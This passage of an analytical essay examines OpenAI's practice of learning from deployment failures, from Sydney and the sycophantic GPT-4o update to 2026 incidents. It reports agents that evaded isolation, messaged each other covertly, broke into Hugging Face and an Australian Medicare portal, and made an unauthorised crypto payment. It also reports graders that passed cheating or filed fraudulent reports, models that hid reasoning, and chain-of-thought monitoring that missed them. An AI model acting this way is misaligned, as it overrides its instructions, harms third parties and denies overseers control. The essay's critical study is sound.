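Robinson instead proposes treating leading models more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before release (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Nuclear engineers also learn from accidents, but an operator has to satisfy a regulator before starting a reactor. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because engineers know how a reactor works, whereas Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and admits that training runs sometimes surprise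 the people who run them. Planners can put more barriers around such a system, but they can't predict everything it will do.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This hardly answers Robinson, who had already described a company that improves its guardrails after things go wrong. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which would have been a better answer because it is closer to what he was asking for. But OpenAI made that change after the Hugging Face breach, so the change also fits his description.

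### Agreed limits on superintelligence

OpenAI had already accepted in principle that at least one kind of system should not be released first and fixed later. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published that November, it called it obvious that nobody should deploy a superintelligence that they cannot "robustly align and control". The statement covers only deployment, so a company could respect it and still build a superintelligence, or use one internally if it did not count that as deploying it.

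Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November 2026 goes further, because it would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, whoever uses it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026) quotes their reason in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*: even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding".

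Any such limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI proposes perplexity, an idea that Pachocki had put forward the week before. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each word or piece of a word). Researchers take a text, look up the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and calculate:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next word)

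perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every actual next word a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, meaning it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agree not to go below.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that the measure was exactly the right one, but thought it much better than compute alone, because companies keep getting more out of the same computing power. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he did not trust it, thanked the company for publishing its scores and said this was more than Anthropic had done.

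Anthropic did so on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One weakness is that researchers measure the loss of the raw model, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss would not restrict that later training. If the limit were a perplexity of 5, to use an invented number, a company could stop at 5.1 and put all its remaining chips into reinforcement learning. Its model might become far better at breaking into computers while the official score stayed the same.

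Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model is trying to do, but Altman and Brockman would use it only to decide when a developer has to prove something. At the first threshold, the developer would have to prove that people can still monitor what its models do. Pachocki says OpenAI's own ability to do this is getting worse, so OpenAI might have trouble meeting that requirement if the first threshold were close to today's models.

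Nobody knows whether it would be close. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal does not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores either, because the company calculates them on its own internal code. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says that it paused training its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The argument for shared rules is fair, and the clause about competitors in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how easily a company could loosen a purely voluntary standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, went further the same day, publishing proposals for legislation and saying that Anthropic would delay the initial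 training of its next models by at least six weeks.

### Whether the safeguards come first

In their proposal, Altman and Brockman accept that some safeguards must be in place before a developer builds a system, let alone releases it. OpenAI has had conditions for stopping development since its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, five months after it founded the Superalignment team to prepare for future systems, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. Altman and Brockman would now apply the condition to a model's general intelligence as well as to particular dangers such as cyberattacks, and would ask every leading company to accept it.

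But they would still proceed in steps. A developer would show that its safeguards work on its existing models, then build a stronger model. This is useful only if the safeguards keep working above the limit, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2022 about whether they would. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could pass every test on one model, then miss a great deal in the next if that model writes down less of its thinking.

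## Has learning from deployment caught serious failures?

Learning from deployment has caught some serious failures at OpenAI. In 2025 users exposed a fault that the company's tests had missed, and in 2026 OpenAI suspended access to an internal model because of problems staff had found with it. But people at the company sometimes received warnings weeks before anyone acted on them, and in several cases outsiders noticed the problem first.

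### An early GPT-4 in India

In November 2022, eight months before OpenAI founded the Superalignment team, Microsoft tested a chatbot running on an early version of GPT-4 with Bing users in India. Microsoft did not wait for approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI that was meant to review such models before release. Microsoft later wrote that the two companies had established the board's procedures in 2021, well before any law required them, and had used them on several leading models, including GPT-4.

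Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that OpenAI's leaders did not know at the time that Microsoft had gone ahead with it. If so, Microsoft was mainly to blame for skipping the review. Altman's failure to tell OpenAI's board about the test is a separate matter, and how bad it looks depends on when he found out.

The test in India exposed the chatbot's faults, as a limited release should, and some users' complaints were on record before Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023. The faults then reappeared before a much larger audience. The chatbot wrote to the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him, as Fortune (2023) recounted. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft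 rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. It could have started with that limit if someone had acted on the Indian complaints.

Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", and that the results had informed its work on the new Bing. It also denied that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, and did not confirm that they had until after the New Yorker published its investigation in 2026. Until then, outside researchers could not be sure that the complaints were evidence about GPT-4.

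Mowshowitz thinks the test had a lasting bad effect because it helped put the idea of Sydney into the text that later models train on, though the February launch would probably have done that anyway. Otherwise the failure was a good one to learn from, because users noticed it, nobody has reported lasting harm from it, and the product Microsoft launched three months later had similar faults. The companies seem to have wasted much of that opportunity.

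### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the same week that Sutskever and Leike resigned. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Employees had complained about the compressed testing, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The Post also reported that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

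A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, speaking anonymously, gave a different account, saying that the timing had been "squeezed" but a week was enough to complete the tests. He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed the process and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

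The fallback plan was sensible because OpenAI could act on a bad result without cancelling the launch. But it would have helped only if the danger showed up within a week and the advisers recognised it quickly. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and nobody has since reported a catastrophic ability that the tests missed.

This failure was in OpenAI's procedure, and the company was well placed to learn from it because staff noticed at once, no disaster followed, and the next model would face the same pressure. Held promised more time in future, and the member of the preparedness team recalled that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" But in 2025, Windows Central reported that OpenAI might be about to release its o3 model after giving testers less than a week. Someone quoted in the article called the haste "reckless" and blamed demand for the model. If the report was right, OpenAI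 had recognized the problem but not corrected it.

### The update that flattered its users

Release did expose a failure in GPT-4o a year after the model's launch. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

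The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested them separately. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users then tried the update and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

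The trial with real users was falsely reassuring because it measured user approval, as the training had, and flattery tends to win approval. Wentworth had worried in 2022 that RLHF would hide problems in roughly this way. Employees with a clear idea of how the model should behave came closest to catching the fault, but the company overruled them.

The full release exposed the mistake, and OpenAI corrected it within days. It finished rolling out the update on a Friday and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added tests for sycophancy, promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when the figures looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch. OpenAI also learned something it could hardly have found out in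 a laboratory, which was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had not seen this as much a year earlier, and called it one of its biggest lessons.

Users noticed the problem quickly partly because the change was sudden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model flatters people in 5% of its answers and an update raises this to 30%. Users will notice over a weekend. If 25 updates each add one percentage point, the model also reaches 30%, but each version seems normal compared with the one before it. OpenAI's new tests should help catch gradual changes, provided the company compares every version with a fixed standard.

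Restoring an old model also doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already taken. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) examined the episode and the resulting harms. It responded to a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". Some people who take such advice may fare badly, even though society easily survives a failure like this.

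### The long-running model

In its July 2026 account, OpenAI described a more worrying failure and a more thorough response. The model could work alone on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored what the model did. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the problem, partly because the company had designed them for models that worked for shorter periods.

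In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on an internal channel. The model instead followed the rules of a public competition and published its entry online. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other competitors had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries drew on it. The leaked result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but OpenAI would have been too late to contain it if it had been dangerous.

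OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews a task as a whole, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can stop the work and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention.

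OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so a company must combine testing with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause. In this case, limited use revealed a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI responded before giving the model to more people.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026) praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but argued that it had treated the symptoms. In his view, the model put finishing the task above its instructions and what its user plainly wanted, and better memory would not fix that. He wrote that developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch each new fault as it appears, but that iteration can work if they use it to find the underlying problem.

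He is right that OpenAI published stronger evidence about catching bad behaviour than about preventing it. But OpenAI reported that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, so it was not relying on the monitor alone. Without figures for how often the model misbehaved before and after these changes, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the monitor and how much from changes to the model.

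Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring whole tasks. He told Scientific American that this kind of oversight should be standard. His complaint applies to learning from failures in general, since companies sometimes learn from a failure what they could have worked out beforehand.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators linked some suspicious activity on the company's systems to the break-in at Hugging Face.

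OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the history of that break-in back to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran many copies of them as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, and meant most of them to work separately and without the internet. Some found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. In late May, an internal team saw an instance of the messaging and some of the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who would later have to respond did not learn how significant this was.

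On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and brought it down. The security team closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service. Because nobody had understood the wider problem, OpenAI then resumed its tests of the models' hacking abilities. Over the following days, agents looking for answers to those tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the internal team's first observation. The company announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

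Someone at OpenAI had seen the failure in May. But a company learns nothing from an observation unless it reaches somebody who understands it and can stop the work. OpenAI had written in 2025 that the best time to act is before risks "fully materialize", when the first signs of harm begin to surface. By that standard, May was the time to intervene.

OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitoring on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The testers had also left out protections that OpenAI gives its customers, because they wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In a later experiment, adding the public ChatGPT's instructions and software cut the models' tendency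 to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions.

That is a large reduction, but the number of attacks also depends on the number of runs. If one run in ten led to an attack (an invented figure), a hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to one in a thousand. A company that made 50,000 runs would still face about 50 attacks.

Missing a failure can also make the next one more likely. OpenAI found that complicated cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. If an automated grader gives full marks to an agent that stole the answer, training adjusts the model to do the same thing again, without the developers knowing about the theft.

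OpenAI noticed the failure late, but it called the incident a "warning shot" and made large changes. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with software tools. The people on call should stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a very serious alert was a false alarm. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in August.

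### What outsiders found first

More cases emerged in September. Agents had also been leaving messages on DseWiki, a German-language site about programming, where they made more than 15,000 edits. A moderator spotted them in June and began deleting their pages. According to SiliconANGLE, visitors from OpenAI's network first browsed the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. This suggests that somebody at OpenAI had found the problem almost three weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

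OpenAI told the public about the wiki incident only after Reuters had reported it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". OpenAI also said it had long treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be written up in its research publications. That approach made sense when a misaligned model produced odd answers in a laboratory, but it works badly when a volunteer has to clean up thousands of pages.

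On 9 September, Fortune reported that new data showed agents reaching a dozen more websites. For example, a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single news article. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents targeted other sites, but until then had given details only about Hugging Face.

Later that month the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent had opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the files held aggregated medical statistics, that the agent had not reached any individual's data and that the impact was "relatively minor", but he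 called the delay utterly unacceptable (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

The Australian government set up a taskforce to find out whether the agent's actions had broken the law and whether the law was adequate. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems. For about three months, the people responsible for those systems did not know they had a reason to check them for damage.

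OpenAI began publishing such cases under a new disclosure framework on 17 September, starting with six, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). By 16 October its public list had 19. They dated from January to 6 October, but most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI had not found or disclosed them until months later. Four were new that week, all from June. OpenAI had not known about three of them until August or September, and it rated two of the four critical.

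Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes a critical case in which an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site had refused its request. OpenAI did not name the website, which may be different from the one already mentioned. In another case, an agent made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September. Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should take these actions, then took them anyway. Records that could have revealed the problem therefore existed at the time, and they were unusually easy to interpret.

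An automated grader also assessed the agent that took the hospital data. It did not consistently flag the behaviour, and marked some of the agent's answers correct. In the incident of 6 October, a grader itself tried to submit fraudulent reports about its findings. Leike's plan in 2023 had depended on AI helping people to judge other AI. These cases show why he also wanted to test the AI that does the judging, though they don't show that the idea is hopeless.

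OpenAI publishes the list voluntarily. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events. The nineteen cases are therefore only those that OpenAI had found, thought worth reporting and finished writing up. The true number could be much higher, and a rise in the published total might only mean that the company had become better at finding cases.

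### Noisy failures

OpenAI can reasonably reply that the same record supports its philosophy. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment blog in January 2026, before most of these incidents, repeated the company's argument that laboratory tests miss some faults. It proposed having reasoning models study how users respond, to detect when something has gone wrong and work out what. The sycophantic update and the long-running model both fit this argument. Nobody had written tests that would have caught these failures, and OpenAI wrote such tests once it had seen them.

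Critics can accept all of this and still doubt that the approach will keep working, because the agents of 2026 were bad at staying hidden. They crashed a server, edited a wiki thousands of times and left traces on a university's public statistics page. They wrote down their doubts and sometimes their intentions. OpenAI found that they got in one another's way, and many kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers they needed, because they had misunderstood how the test was marked. Mowshowitz thinks developers have been "absurdly lucky" that models give themselves away like this. Many of the agents escaped their restrictions to deliver finished work to people, who therefore noticed.

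Barak expected systems to fail visibly before they became dangerous, and that has held up well so far. Yudkowsky expected the visible failures to stop at some point, and no one can tell from a record of visible failures how far away that point is.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is also becoming less reliable, so OpenAI's estimate that such monitoring would have caught the agents in July applies only to July's models. OpenAI warned that future incidents may not resemble this one and said it was looking for general methods that would also work against unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

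The failures were also survivable partly because the agents were trying to get answers to a test, though they took some private data and credentials on the way. OpenAI could shut them down, and Hugging Face could repair its systems. If a model with similar abilities had been trying to copy itself elsewhere, closing the test might not have been enough. This isn't a fair criticism of OpenAI's response, which was serious. But surviving a weak system's failure is not much evidence that people would survive the same failure in a stronger one.

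### When the strongest models stay inside

Several of the most serious cases involved models that nobody outside OpenAI could use. 80,000 Hours found it concerning that the most alarming AI behaviour yet seen came from a model that the public and the government could not see. It also cited a May 2026 assessment in which METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 44 similar incidents inside leading AI companies, each involving an agent that knowingly overstepped its instructions.

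Companies may keep a model internal because they want to test it or because it is an experiment they never meant to sell. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions. At the time, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

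By November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" versions of it. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

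OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use more directly, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. The Hugging Face incident supports the first point, since OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. Transformer, a publication about AI, likewise concluded that AI companies run models internally without the safeguards that protect the public.

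Internal use can still be a good stage for learning about a model. The company knows who the users are, can keep complete records and can switch the model off without breaking a promise to customers. Its researchers are better than most people at recognising odd behaviour. They also give the model long, difficult technical tasks, which are probably closer to what the next system will do than most chatbot conversations are. OpenAI learned about its long-running model through internal use.

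But a small group of users will usually miss rare faults. Suppose that a model does something harmful once in every million tasks, and that 5,000 employees give it 20 tasks each. They have about a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If the public then gives the model 100 million tasks, the fault will appear about 100 times. If the fault is a rude answer, the company would do well to release the model and learn from the complaints, but 100 attacks on hospital computers would do far too much harm to justify learning this way.

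Automated monitoring can narrow this gap, because a company can have agents carry out millions of tasks without any customers. But somebody must decide what the monitors should detect. In 2026 OpenAI's internal monitors did not cover the relevant tests, and a wiki moderator and Hugging Face helped reveal what had happened. If a future model misbehaves without touching anybody else's systems, outsiders like these will not see it. Employees might, but confidentiality can keep them from describing what they saw.

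Mills also reported that some people favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products built with them, for example in science or business. Customers could report faults in the products but would learn much less about how the model behaved while making them, which is when most of the 2026 incidents occurred.

Keeping the best models internal also makes the lessons from one release less useful for the next. If a public model's successor is already writing code and producing data inside the company, staff have begun to rely on it before the public has tested anything similar. Any hidden fault in it could then affect the models they build next. The public would also lose the time to adjust that OpenAI promised in 2023, because people cannot prepare for abilities they have never seen.

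### The cases compared

The last column of the table applies the three conditions to the main cases: whether the failure was noticed, whether it was survived, and whether it was similar to what the next system will do.

| Case | Who noticed, and how soon | What changed | Did the conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Users, months before the wide launch | Little before launch; a limit on conversations afterwards | Yes, but the companies made little use of the warning |
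| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Staff, at once | A promise of more time, reportedly not kept for o3 | Yes, for a fault in procedure |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | Some testers before launch; OpenAI within days of it | Old version restored, new tests added | Yes, though a slower change might escape notice |
| Long-running model, 2026 | OpenAI, during limited internal use | Access paused, safeguards rebuilt, access restored | Noticed and survived; later models may hide more |
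| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | An OpenAI team in late May; Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Training paused, monitoring extended | Noticed late; survived; later models may hide more |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI told the agency about three months later | Government taskforce set up | Noticed late; survived; resemblance uncertain |
| The 19 published incidents, 2026 | Mostly OpenAI, often months later | Internet access blocked in training and tests, grading improved | Often noticed late; survived; resemblance uncertain |
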